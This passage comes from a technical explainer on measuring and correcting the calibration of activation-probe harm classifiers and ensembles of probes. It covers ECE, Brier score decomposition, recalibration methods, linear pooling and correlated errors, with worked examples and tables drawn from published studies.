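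In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this upward bias grows as the true calibration error shrinks, so ECE is least reliable for the best-calibrated classifiers. Using fewer bins reduces the noise but introduces a downward bias. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) explains that binning can understate the true error because errors inside a bin can cancel. If half the inputs in a bin score 0.81 and 89% of them are harmful, while the other half score 0.89 and 81% are harmful, the mean score and the harmful fraction are both 0.85, so the bin shows no error.

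*V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates calibration error by fitting a correction to the scores and measuring how much the correction improves predictions on held-out data. A poorly fitted correction can only lower this estimate, so noise no longer makes a calibrated probe look miscalibrated.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average of (score − label)² over all test inputs, and lower is better. It needs no bins. Its expected value is lowest when every score equals the true probability, so a developer can't improve it by making scores more extreme or more cautious than the evidence supports.

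If the inputs in each bin share one score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between score and observed frequency, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's observed frequency and the base rate π. It is high when the probe separates inputs into groups with very different rates of harm. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which depends only on the test set. The three probes from the start of the section, and the probe that always gives 0.5, come out as follows:

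| Scores | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.098 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.180 |
| Always 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The first three probes have the same resolution because they sort the inputs in the same way. The last probe has the same reliability as the second, and its poor Brier score comes entirely from its lack of resolution. The two would have the same ECE.

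Like F1, the Brier score isn't comparable between test sets with different base rates. At a base rate of 10%, a probe that gives every input a score of 0.10 has a Brier score of 0.09, the same as the best probe in the table.

ECE and the Brier score can rank probes differently. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares probes with confidence signals taken from a language model's output. Before any correction, a linear probe had the lowest Brier score of all the methods, at 0.198, while a small neural-network probe had the lowest ECE and a Brier score of 0.202. Always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25, so neither probe was very informative.

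The Brier score can also show the direction of the error. A calibrated probe's expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p) over its scores p. Subtracting that average from the actual Brier score gives the signed calibration gap, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. The gap is 0.088 for the 0.99 probe, 0 for the 0.90 probe and −0.060 for the 0.60 probe. A score p with an observed frequency q contributes (2p − 1)(p − q) to the gap, and contributions of opposite sign can cancel, so a gap of zero does not prove that a probe is calibrated.

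### Why probes tend to be overconfident

A linear probe often has more weights than training examples. With 4,096 activations per input, a linear classifier can almost always separate 800 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Once the probe separates its training set, multiplying all the weights by a number above 1 moves every training score closer to its label and lowers the training loss, so logistic regression has no finite solution. As Bai and colleagues note, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, and the scores approach 0 and 1. The probe also gives extreme scores to new inputs, including some that it misclassifies.

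More data reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it. Bai and colleagues studied logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, under the favourable assumptions that the inputs follow a normal distribution and a logistic model generated the labels. They proved that when the number of dimensions d and the number of examples n are both large, the classifier is overconfident at every score above 0.5. When d/n is small, the overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves it. They also found overconfidence in a simulation with 2,000 examples and only 100 dimensions.

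The overconfidence has two sources. The fitted weights are too large, and they also point in a somewhat wrong direction. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, worked out the correction for the second problem. Let θ be the angle between the fitted direction and the true one, and scale both the true and the fitted logits to a standard deviation of 1. The calibrated logit is then approximately:

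fitted logit × cos θ / √(1 + 0.39 sin² θ)

At an angle of 60 degrees, the factor is 0.44, so a fitted logit of 2 (a score of 0.88) should shrink to a logit of 0.88 (a score of 0.71). This shrinkage is needed for calibration because the fitted direction captures only part of what determines the label, and the rest behaves like noise.

Developers usually add a penalty on the squared size of the weights, called L2 regularisation. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) found overconfidence when this penalty is weak and underconfidence when it is strong. They also compared choosing the penalty's strength by minimising the logistic loss on validation data with choosing it by minimising the error rate. Both methods led to nearly the same test performance, but minimising the logistic loss gave much less overconfidence,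 except when there were many examples and noisy labels. Theory therefore predicts overconfidence for weakly penalised probes with little data, but not for every probe.

### Correcting the scores

Recalibration leaves the probe as it is and fits a map from its raw scores to probabilities. The map needs labelled inputs that the probe did not train on, because an overfitted probe's extreme scores are nearly all right on its training data. The same methods work on an ensemble's combined score. Three of them are common:

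- Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T. Dividing by 2.09 turns scores of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.90 and 0.10, and dividing by 0.18 does the same for scores of 0.60 and 0.40, so this method would make the three example probes identical. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, it can't reduce accuracy.
- Platt scaling replaces the logit with A × logit + B, where A and B come from a logistic regression on the held-out data. The shift B can correct scores that are too low or too high throughout, which temperature scaling can't do. It can also move inputs across a threshold of 0.5, so the developer has to choose the threshold again.
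- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It can correct an error of almost any shape, as long as higher scores do mean more harm.

Platt scaling has some theoretical support for probes with little training data. Li and Sur proved that, under assumptions similar to those of Bai and colleagues, Platt scaling with enough held-out data converges to the best calibrated predictor that uses only the probe's logit. In a simulation, they trained a classifier on 1,000 examples with 2,000 dimensions, and the Platt-scaled scores approached the ideal ones as the held-out set grew.

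None of these methods adds information about which inputs are harmful. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tested four recalibration methods on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When the study split its samples at random, all four methods brought the ECE of almost every confidence score close to zero, including the least informative scores. A low ECE after recalibration is therefore weak evidence that a score is useful. The scores were harder to correct when the test samples concerned secret words absent from the calibration data, which suggests that calibration can fail on new inputs.

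Calibration maps can overfit too. Isotonic regression is the most vulnerable because it has many steps. If the highest-scoring calibration input is harmful, the fitted function gives a probability of 1 to every score at or above that input's score. Suppose 90% of the inputs in the highest score range are harmful. Then this happens nine times out of ten, and on average nine harmful inputs rank above the first harmless one. With 100 calibration inputs, the top 9% of scores could easily get a probability of 1 when the correct value is 0.9.

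Platt scaling fits only two numbers but still needs enough examples of the rarer class. With 10 harmful inputs among 1,000, the standard error of the intercept B is at least about 0.3, so a true probability of 1% could easily be estimated as 0.7% or 1.4%. If the scores separate the calibration set perfectly, the regression has no finite solution, just as in training.

### Evidence from three kinds of probe

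In published measurements, probe calibration ranges from very poor to almost perfect. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested probes that detect whether an answer to a medical question is correct (*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*). Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect machine-written text (*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*). McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*).

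| | Mishra and colleagues | Quaremba and colleagues | McKenzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 800 | 1,500 | about 8,000 |
| Size of each activation vector | 2,304 to 4,096 | 100 per layer, after compression | 8,192 |
| Inputs per calibration test | about 100 | 500 | 86 to 2,984 |
| AUROC | 0.61 to 0.81 | at least 0.9998 | 0.92 on average |
| Calibration | Mean raw ECE 0.341 | ECE 0.010 or less | Scores mostly too low |

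The medical study started from 500 exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles. For each of four language models, Mishra and colleagues trained probes on the textbook style and tested them on all four styles, which gives 16 conditions. They used half of the held-out inputs to fit the recalibration maps and the other half to measure ECE in ten bins.

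| Style of the test inputs | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Many raw scores were close to 0 or 1. For one question about p-values, a probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the correct one 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which made them less extreme, but the wrong answer still scored higher. The theory predicts extreme scores when a probe is fit to 800 examples in thousands of dimensions. The probes had an L2 penalty, but it was evidently too weak to prevent such scores.

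Twelve of the 16 conditions use a style the probes were not trained on, so the mean of 0.341 overstates the error on familiar inputs. The small test sets also inflate the recalibrated figures. Mishra and colleagues point out that after Platt scaling, only one condition fell below 0.05, a common standard for good calibration. But with about 100 test inputs, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.1, so the 0.086 for the textbook style is as low as can be expected.

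They attribute the weaker results of isotonic regression to overfitting. That can't be the whole explanation, because the calibration sets were equally large for all styles and the two methods did about equally well on textbook inputs. The change of style probably matters too, because it pushes more scores towards 0 and 1, where the steps of an isotonic fit are least reliable.

The near-perfect result for machine-written text comes from a much easier task. Quaremba and colleagues report ECE for four datasets on which their probes rank almost every machine-written text above every human one. If a probe gives only scores of 0 and 1, its ECE equals its error rate, so a detector that is almost never wrong can have an ECE near zero even with such extreme scores. The medical probes were wrong on 37% of inputs on average, and their raw ECE on the full held-out sets averaged 0.29, so they were not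 far from giving only 0s and 1s.

Compressing the activations to 100 numbers per layer could also have lowered the ECE, since it leaves fewer weights to fit. But one of the two detectors reads all 32 layers, so it has 3,200 inputs for 1,500 training examples, and its ECE was still only 0.000 to 0.007. The ease of the task is therefore the better explanation. Quaremba and colleagues also tested harder datasets, with AUROCs down to 0.89, and ECE figures for those would be better evidence of how well such probes are calibrated in general.

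McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on synthetic texts and tested them on six other datasets, with labels from the language model GPT-4o. The reliability curves of their three best designs lie mostly above the diagonal, so the share of high-stakes inputs was usually larger than the scores implied. Scores that are too low in this way can be either overconfident or underconfident. A score of 0.2 is overconfident if 40% of such inputs are high-stakes, and a score of 0.7 is underconfident if 90% are. The curves were worst on a mental health dataset and on a set of medical dialogues. The medical set has only 86 test inputs, so noise probably explains much of its error.

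The change from synthetic to real text may explain the low scores. If the synthetic high-stakes examples were more blatant than real ones, real cases would score lower than they should. The labels may contribute too. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that human judgements matched the GPT-4o labels 86.7% of the time. If GPT-4o labels conversations high-stakes more often than people do, some of the apparent underestimation comes from the labels.

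The make-up of the test sets also affects the result. McKenzie and colleagues removed inputs that GPT-4o classified as ambiguous and balanced each set so that half the inputs were high-stakes. Suppose 70% of the test inputs with a score of 0.5 are high-stakes, so the score is too low. In traffic where only 10% of inputs are high-stakes, but each class otherwise looks the same as in the test sets, the odds that an input is high-stakes would be nine times lower at every score. About 21% of inputs with a score of 0.5 would then be high-stakes, so the score would be far too high.

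## Why calibrated probes can form a miscalibrated ensemble

Calibrating every probe in an ensemble does not calibrate the ensemble's average score. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is always uncalibrated if at least two forecasts with positive weight differ. The average also lacks sharpness, because its scores stay too close to the base rate. The theorem applies to probes with the same target. When each probe detects a different kind of harm, the average fails for another reason.

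### Two probes with 80% accuracy

Suppose half of all inputs are harmful. Each of two probes catches 80% of the harmful inputs and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. Each probe gives a score of 0.8 to the inputs it flags and 0.2 to the rest, so both are calibrated. Their mistakes are conditionally independent. This means that among harmful inputs, a miss by one probe doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, and the same holds for false alarms among harmless inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, the two probes produce these results:

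| Probes that flag the input | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 320 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| One | 160 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 20 | 320 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

When both probes flag an input, their average score is 0.8, although 94% of such inputs are harmful. One flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.80/0.20 = 4. If the odds start even, two independent flags raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The average can't reach 0.94 because it never exceeds the highest member score.

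Now suppose the second probe is an exact copy of the first. Its flag adds no evidence, so 80% of the inputs that both flag are harmful, and the average of 0.8 is correct. A developer who multiplied the odds as if the probes were independent would get 0.94, which is overconfident.

Mean accuracy and mean F1 are 0.80 for both pairs, and every probe is perfectly calibrated. A developer can't tell from the averages or the probes' reliability diagrams whether the right score when both probes flag an input is 0.80 or 0.94, because that depends on how often the probes are wrong on the same inputs.

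In an example from Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), one doctor sees only a patient's MRI scan and another sees only a blood test, and each puts the probability that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Someone who saw both results would be more confident, but the average is still 0.9. Satopää shows that, in a simple model where separate pieces of evidence add up, an equal average of two forecasts gives full weight to the evidence they share and half weight to evidence that only one of them has. Averaging therefore works best when the forecasters use much the same information.

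Other kinds of average have a similar weakness. Satopää proved that a rule can't make full use of the forecasters' information if its combined forecast always lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when they disagree. The proof assumes that each forecaster has a finite amount of information. The theorem covers trimmed means, the median in most cases, and averages of logits, such as the one in Anthropic's system. The weights in an average of logits add up to 1, so two scores of 0.8 produce a combined score of 0.8. In the example with independent probes, the correct weight on each logit would be 1.

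### How disagreement changes the signed calibration gap

The signed calibration gap, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence, shows how much confidence averaging removes. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived an exact formula for it. If member i has weight wᵢ, score pᵢ and signed gap Gᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the gap of the linear pool is:

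G(pool) = Σ wᵢGᵢ − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ × mean of (pᵢ − pⱼ)²

The first term is the members' average gap. The second is a weighted sum of the mean squared differences between their scores, and it can only lower the result.

The derivation takes a few lines. For one input with score p and label y, the contribution to the gap is (p − y)² − p(1 − p). Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the expression simplifies to:

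2p² − 2py − p + y

Every term except 2p² is linear in p or does not contain p, so for those terms averaging the scores first gives the same result as averaging the members' contributions. The square of the average score, however, is lower than the average of the squared scores by the variance of the members' scores on that input. The pool's gap is therefore lower than the members' average gap by twice this variance, averaged over all inputs. Twice the variance equals the double sum in the formula.

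In the example, both probes have a gap of 0. When the probes are independent, they disagree on 32% of inputs, where their scores differ by 0.6. The double sum counts the pair in both orders, each with weight 0.5 × 0.5, so the pool's gap is 0 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.32 × 0.6² = −0.058. Subtracting the pool's average p(1 − p), 0.189, from its Brier score, 0.131, gives the same gap. If the second probe is a copy of the first, their scores never differ and the gap stays at 0.

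The formula also gives a short proof that a pool of calibrated members is uncalibrated if two members with positive weight differ on some inputs. A calibrated score has a gap of 0, so every member's gap is 0, and the difference between the two members makes the pool's gap negative.

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, generalised this result to a large family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score. The members don't have to be calibrated at every score, as long as each has a gap of zero on average. Krüger attributes the underconfidence to disagreement among the members, which lowers the pool's actual Brier score and raises, by the same amount, the Brier score the pool would have if its own scores were correct. In the example, the actual score falls from 0.160 for a single member to 0.131 for the pool, while the hypothetical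 score rises from 0.160 to 0.189. These two changes of 0.029 add up to the gap of 0.058.

When the members are calibrated, the pool's gap is therefore twice its improvement in Brier score over the average member. The underconfidence is a reason to correct the pooled score rather than to prefer a single probe.

A developer can measure the disagreement term on unlabelled traffic, but needs labels to measure the members' average gap. Changing the weights can't make up for underconfident members, because if every member's gap is zero or negative, so is the gap of every weighted average.

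### When averaging helps overconfident probes

Weakly penalised probes trained on little data tend to be overconfident, so the loss of confidence from averaging can be useful. Suppose the two probes make the same decisions as before but give scores of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Each then has a signed gap of 0.135. The table compares independent probes, exact copies, and an intermediate case in which the second probe copies the first on a random half of inputs and is independent on the rest.

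| Second probe | Inputs on which the two disagree | True probability when both flag | Pool's gap, scores 0.8 and 0.2 | Pool's gap, scores 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 32% | 0.94 | −0.058 | 0.005 |
| Copies half the time | 16% | 0.86 | −0.029 | 0.070 |
| Always copies | 0% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.135 |

The average of two overconfident probes is almost perfectly calibrated if their mistakes are independent. When both flag an input, the average score is 0.95 and the true probability is 0.94. If one probe is an exact copy of the other, averaging has no effect, and the ensemble is as overconfident as each probe. Averaging offsets overconfidence only to the extent that the probes' scores differ, which depends largely on how the developer trained them.

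Research on other kinds of forecast supports this. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that a linear pool is at least as spread out as its least spread-out member. They suggest this helps explain why pooling works well in practice, where individual forecasts are often too narrow. Jose and Grushka-Cockayne, who studied economists' survey forecasts, note that a pool stays overconfident when its members are overconfident and not very diverse. They suggest widening the pooled forecast in that case by leaving out the moderate forecasts and averaging the rest.

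Each additional member has less effect than the last. With M equally weighted members, the disagreement term is (1 − 1/M) times the mean squared difference between two different members. Two members therefore produce half of the largest possible reduction in confidence, and ten produce 90%. If the members are nearly identical, even a hundred will barely change the gap.

### Experiments with image classifiers

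The main experiments on calibration before and after pooling date from 2020 and 2021 and use image classifiers. These networks are much larger than probes and choose among 10 or 100 classes. The identity above is for two classes, but the same pattern appears in the results of these experiments.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, trained ensembles of ten networks for each of four network types on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for calibration. The ECE figures here are confidence-based.

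| Network type | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble | ECE, ensemble after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1% | 49.2% | 0.029 | 0.116 | 0.022 |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 0.094 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Wide ResNet | 80.1% | 83.5% | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.018 |

Averaging improved accuracy for all four types, but its effect on calibration depended on the networks being averaged. The single LeNet networks were close to calibrated, and averaging them quadrupled the ECE. The DenseNets were overconfident, and averaging removed most of their calibration error. A researcher who tested only DenseNets might have concluded that ensembles are naturally well calibrated.

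Wu and Gales also combined the four ensembles into a larger one with equal weights. When they calibrated each of the four separately, the combined ECE was 0.122. Recalibrating the combined output as well reduced it to 0.022, and calibrating only the combined output gave an ECE of 0.020. Most of the miscalibration came from LeNet, whose predictions differ greatly from those of the three more accurate types. Without LeNet, the average of the calibrated ensembles had an ECE of 0.019.

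Rahaman and Thiery compared calibrating networks before pooling them with calibrating the pool afterwards, using the full CIFAR-100 training set. The individual networks had an average ECE of 0.098, and their pool had an ECE of 0.059. Calibrating each network separately cut the average ECE to 0.021, but the pool of calibrated networks had an ECE of 0.132. Pooling the original networks first and calibrating the result gave 0.034. Accuracy was 78.4% for all three ensembles, so a reader could not tell from accuracy which one had usable probabilities.

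Their main experiments use much smaller training sets, which makes them more relevant to probes. In one, they had only 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They trained the networks with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. Ensembles of different sizes had the following results:

| Networks in the ensemble | Brier score | ECE | ECE when calibrated after pooling |
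|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.073 | |
| 4 | 0.440 | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.435 | 0.134 | 0.030 |
| 15 | 0.432 | 0.139 | 0.032 |

As the ensemble grew, its Brier score improved while its ECE got worse, as the identity predicts for members that are already underconfident. ECE rose by 0.051, 0.061 and 0.066 over a single network, close to proportional to 1 − 1/M, which is 0.75, 0.875 and 0.93. ECE is a different measure from the signed gap, so the close match may be partly luck, but the increase is expected to level off as M grows.

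Rahaman and Thiery also applied one shared temperature to all members, chosen to calibrate the pool. This worked about as well as calibrating after pooling and left the individual networks slightly overconfident. Similarly, in the two-probe example, the independent probes with scores of 0.95 and 0.05 are individually overconfident but form a nearly calibrated pool. A developer who wants a calibrated average may therefore need miscalibrated members.

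### What the accuracy bound assumes

Wu and Gales proved that if all the members of an ensemble and their averaged prediction are calibrated, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. Calibration here means only that mean confidence in the chosen class equals accuracy over the whole test set.

The ensemble's confidence in its chosen class is the average probability that the members assign to that class. Each member assigns at least as much probability to its own first choice as to the ensemble's, so the ensemble's mean confidence can't exceed the members' mean confidence. If the members are calibrated, their mean confidence equals their mean accuracy. If the ensemble is also calibrated, its accuracy equals its mean confidence and therefore can't exceed the members' mean accuracy.

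The bound depends on the plain average being calibrated. In practice, averaging often improves accuracy, and the bound then implies that the average is underconfident. For example, if three independent probes are each 80% accurate and give only scores of 0.8 or 0.2, their average classifies 89.6% of inputs correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but its mean confidence is only 70.4%.

The argument also puts a lower limit on the ensemble's calibration error. Wu and Gales's four types of ensemble have a mean accuracy of 74.2%, and their combination is 83.3% accurate. If all four are calibrated, the combination's mean confidence can be at most about 74%, so its ECE must be at least 0.09, and the measured value was 0.122. The limit does not apply if the combined score is recalibrated, because the result is no longer a plain average of the members' scores.

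### More members in a 2026 medical study

*Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (Albzour and Lam, July 2026) shows that ensemble size can matter little. Albzour and Lam classified 962 images of cervical cells into four grades, from healthy to cancerous, and compared their best network with ensembles of two and three networks, using temperature scaling for calibration.

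| | ECE before calibration | ECE after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 0.073 | 0.004 |
| Two networks | 0.080 | 0.004 |
| Three networks | 0.084 | 0.008 |

Before calibration, ECE rose slightly with each added network. All three networks were underconfident, so averaging could not lower it. The mean of their individual ECEs was 0.080, and the three-network ensemble had an ECE of 0.084. A small difference is expected, since networks that are almost always right seldom disagree by much. Calibration reduced ECE by about 90% or more in every case, and the ensembles then had no consistent advantage over the best single network.

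The study is weak evidence about whether to pool or calibrate first. Applying one temperature to the pooled output can't change accuracy, but the three-network ensemble's accuracy rose from 99.5% to 99.7% after calibration, so Albzour and Lam probably calibrated the networks before averaging them. The networks disagreed so little that this order would do little harm. The differences after calibration are also too small to rank the three options, because each made only three to five mistakes in 962 predictions. Albzour and Lam caution against generalising from such a small dataset.

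### Probes for different kinds of harm

The theorem doesn't cover ensembles in which each probe detects a different category of harm. A developer using such an ensemble may want the probability that an input is harmful in any way, but the probes' scores don't determine that probability.

Suppose three category probes each score an input 0.3, and each score is correct, so among inputs with these three scores, 30% contain the first kind of harm, 30% the second and 30% the third. The chance that such an input contains at least one harm depends on how often the harms occur together.

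| How the harms occur | Chance of any harm | Maximum score | 1 − 0.7³ | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Independently | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Never together | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Each of the three rules is right in one case. The maximum and the average are both 0.30 in every row. In general, the chance of any harm is at least the highest score and at most the sum of the scores, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. Real categories probably fall between these extremes. Fraud and cybercrime often occur in the same request, while fraud and self-harm seldom do.

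The range can be wide even when all the scores are low. If 55 category probes each correctly give an input a score of 0.01, the chance that it is harmful in at least one category can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.55, and is 0.42 if the harms are independent. Someone who looked only at the maximum score, 0.01, would think the input was almost certainly harmless.

Recalibrating the maximum can fix its average error, but it can't restore the information lost by taking the maximum. Suppose the harms never occur together. Of the inputs with a maximum of 0.3, half have one score of 0.3 and two of 0, and the other half have three scores of 0.3. The true probabilities of any harm are 0.3 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. Recalibration would give both groups 0.6, which is calibrated on average but wrong for each group. A developer can separate the groups by fitting a second model that takes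 all the scores as inputs, with a label for whether the input is harmful in any way.

### Recalibrating the combined score

For members with the same target, the remedy is to combine the scores first and then fit a recalibration map to the result. Ranjan and Gneiting concluded that a linear pool needs this step even when its members are perfectly calibrated. They proposed passing the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, with parameters fitted to data. With both parameters set to 3, the function is:

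g(p) = 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵

It turns the scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in the independent example into 0.94, 0.50 and 0.06, which match the observed frequencies.

Temperature scaling also works in that example, with a temperature of 0.5. The right temperature rises to 0.77 if the second probe copies the first half the time, and to 1 if it always does. Because the temperature depends on how often the probes make the same mistakes, a developer can't calculate it from each probe's accuracy or calibration curve. To fit it, the developer has to run the same labelled inputs through every probe.

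At low base rates, temperature scaling can move scores in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and two calibrated probes with conditionally independent evidence both give an input a score of 0.3. Each score raises the odds of harm from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of 3.9. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the probability to 0.62. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logit, which moves scores away from 0.5 and lowers the average score from 0.3 to 0.16. Platt scaling can give the right answer because it can also add a constant to the logit. Doubling the logit and adding 2.2 turns 0.3 into 0.62.

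The example also shows that a pool of calibrated members can be overconfident at some scores. By the signed gap, an average of 0.3 is overconfident here because it implies 70% confidence that the input is harmless, when the true figure is 38%. The identity guarantees a negative gap only over all inputs together. Satopää instead measures confidence by distance from the base rate, which better describes the effect of averaging. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022) likewise rejects the common description of the correction as a shift away from one half.

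The main drawback of recalibration is that it needs labelled data that no member has trained on. Rahaman and Thiery set aside 50 of their 1,000 images, and Albzour and Lam set aside 15% of the training data in each round of cross-validation. Rahaman and Thiery tried fitting the temperature on the training images instead, but this did not improve calibration. If members train on different subsets, an input held out from one may be in the training data of another, so the developer has to reserve a common set before training any of them.

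Holding out data for calibration also leaves less for training. In Wu and Gales's experiment, reserving a tenth of the images reduced the accuracy of individual networks by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. A very small calibration set leaves more data for training but makes the correction less reliable. When Rahaman and Thiery calibrated with 50 images, the resulting ECE averaged 0.033, with a standard deviation of 0.019 across different choices of those images. Calibrating after pooling uses the held-out data efficiently, since the developer fits one map instead of one for each member.

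The fitted map applies only to the ensemble that produced the calibration scores. If the developer later removes one of the two independent probes, the remaining probe is still calibrated, but the old temperature of 0.5 would turn its correct score of 0.8 into 0.94.

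## How shared training data makes probes err together

Ten probes can have different weights and still make mostly the same mistakes. Averaging their scores cancels only the errors that differ between probes. An error that comes from shared training data remains in the ensemble's score, no matter how many probes the developer adds.

### What members can share

| What the members share | Error they have in common |
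|---|---|
| Training examples | Reliance on misleading words, gaps in coverage, the chance make-up of one sample |
| Safe examples, set against different harms | False alarms on harmless text unlike those examples |
| A labeller | The labeller's habitual mistakes |
| Most of their cross-validation folds | Nearly every error that comes from the sample |
| The activations of one language model | Confusion between texts that the model represents alike |

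Misleading words are hard to keep out of training data. On 14 public safety datasets, Wu and Wei found that a classifier that sees only which words occur has an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. They then had a language model write about 520,000 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and tracked words that appeared more often in one kind of request. Even so, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Later edits roughly halved this difference. Any probe trained on such data can learn to treat "never" as a sign of harm, whatever its layer or seed, so all the members of an ensemble may flag the same harmless sentences.

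The chance make-up of a sample also matters, and one simple design shows by how much. A difference-of-means probe takes as its weights the average activations of the harmful examples minus the average activations of the safe ones. Suppose several such probes target different harms, each with its own n harmful examples, but all use the same m safe examples. If activations vary equally in both classes, the sampling error in each probe's weights has a variance proportional to 1/n + 1/m, and only the 1/m part is common to all the probes. The correlation between two probes' errors is therefore:

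(1/m) / (1/n + 1/m) = n / (n + m)

With equal numbers of harmful and safe examples, the correlation is 0.5, even though the probes share no harmful examples. With ten times as many safe examples, it falls to 0.09. But if the safe set contains no questions about computer security, however large it is, a fraud probe and a weapons probe may both raise false alarms on such questions.

Cross-validation produces even more overlap. With ten folds, each member trains on nine, and any two members share eight folds. For difference-of-means probes, the correlation between two members' sampling errors equals the fraction of training data they share, which is 8/9 (0.89) with ten folds and 3/4 (0.75) with five.

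A shared labeller can cause errors that a larger sample can't fix. In McKenzie and colleagues' work on high-stakes conversations, for example, GPT-4o's labels did not always match human judgements. More examples dilute the effect of random mismatches, but if the mismatches follow a pattern, such as GPT-4o rating most medical conversations as high-stakes, every probe can learn that pattern. When the same labeller also labels the test set, these shared mistakes count as correct answers, so the test can't reveal them.

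Probes on the same language model also miss distinctions that the model doesn't represent. Probes at different layers read different activations, but the model computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before. If the model represents a coded request for a weapon almost exactly like an innocent request at every layer, no probe can distinguish the two.

Evidence from other kinds of model suggests that errors overlap even when the designs differ. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compared several types of model trained on the same 16,512 records of Californian house prices. The errors of every pair were positively correlated. Correlations were strong among the random forest, a boosted-tree model and an additive model, and the errors of the two neural networks also resembled each other and those of a linear regression. Eight boosted-tree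 models, each trained with a different variable left out, had moderately to strongly correlated errors. Design can still make a difference, since on a set of small images the errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other types of model.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of shared data, because they include no models trained on separate records. Li and colleagues also define the error as the actual price minus the predicted one, so anything that affects a price but is missing from the data, such as a sea view, enters every model's error. This would happen even if each model had its own training set.

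### The variance of an average

Write eᵢ for member i's error on an input, which is its score minus the true probability of harm. It can be split into three parts:

eᵢ = b + c + uᵢ

The bias b is the average error over all inputs, assumed here to be equal for all members. The common part c varies across inputs but is the same for every member. The member's own part uᵢ comes from its layer, seed or design. The common part and the members' own parts all average zero over the inputs and are uncorrelated with one another.

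Let s² be the variance of each member's error and r the correlation between any two members' errors. The common part then has variance rs², and each member's own part has variance (1 − r)s². Averaging K members leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the own parts by K, so the error of the average has variance:

s² (r + (1 − r)/K)

K members with uncorrelated errors would have a variance of s²/K. The effective number of members is the number of uncorrelated members that would give the same variance as the actual ensemble:

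effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

| Error correlation r | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
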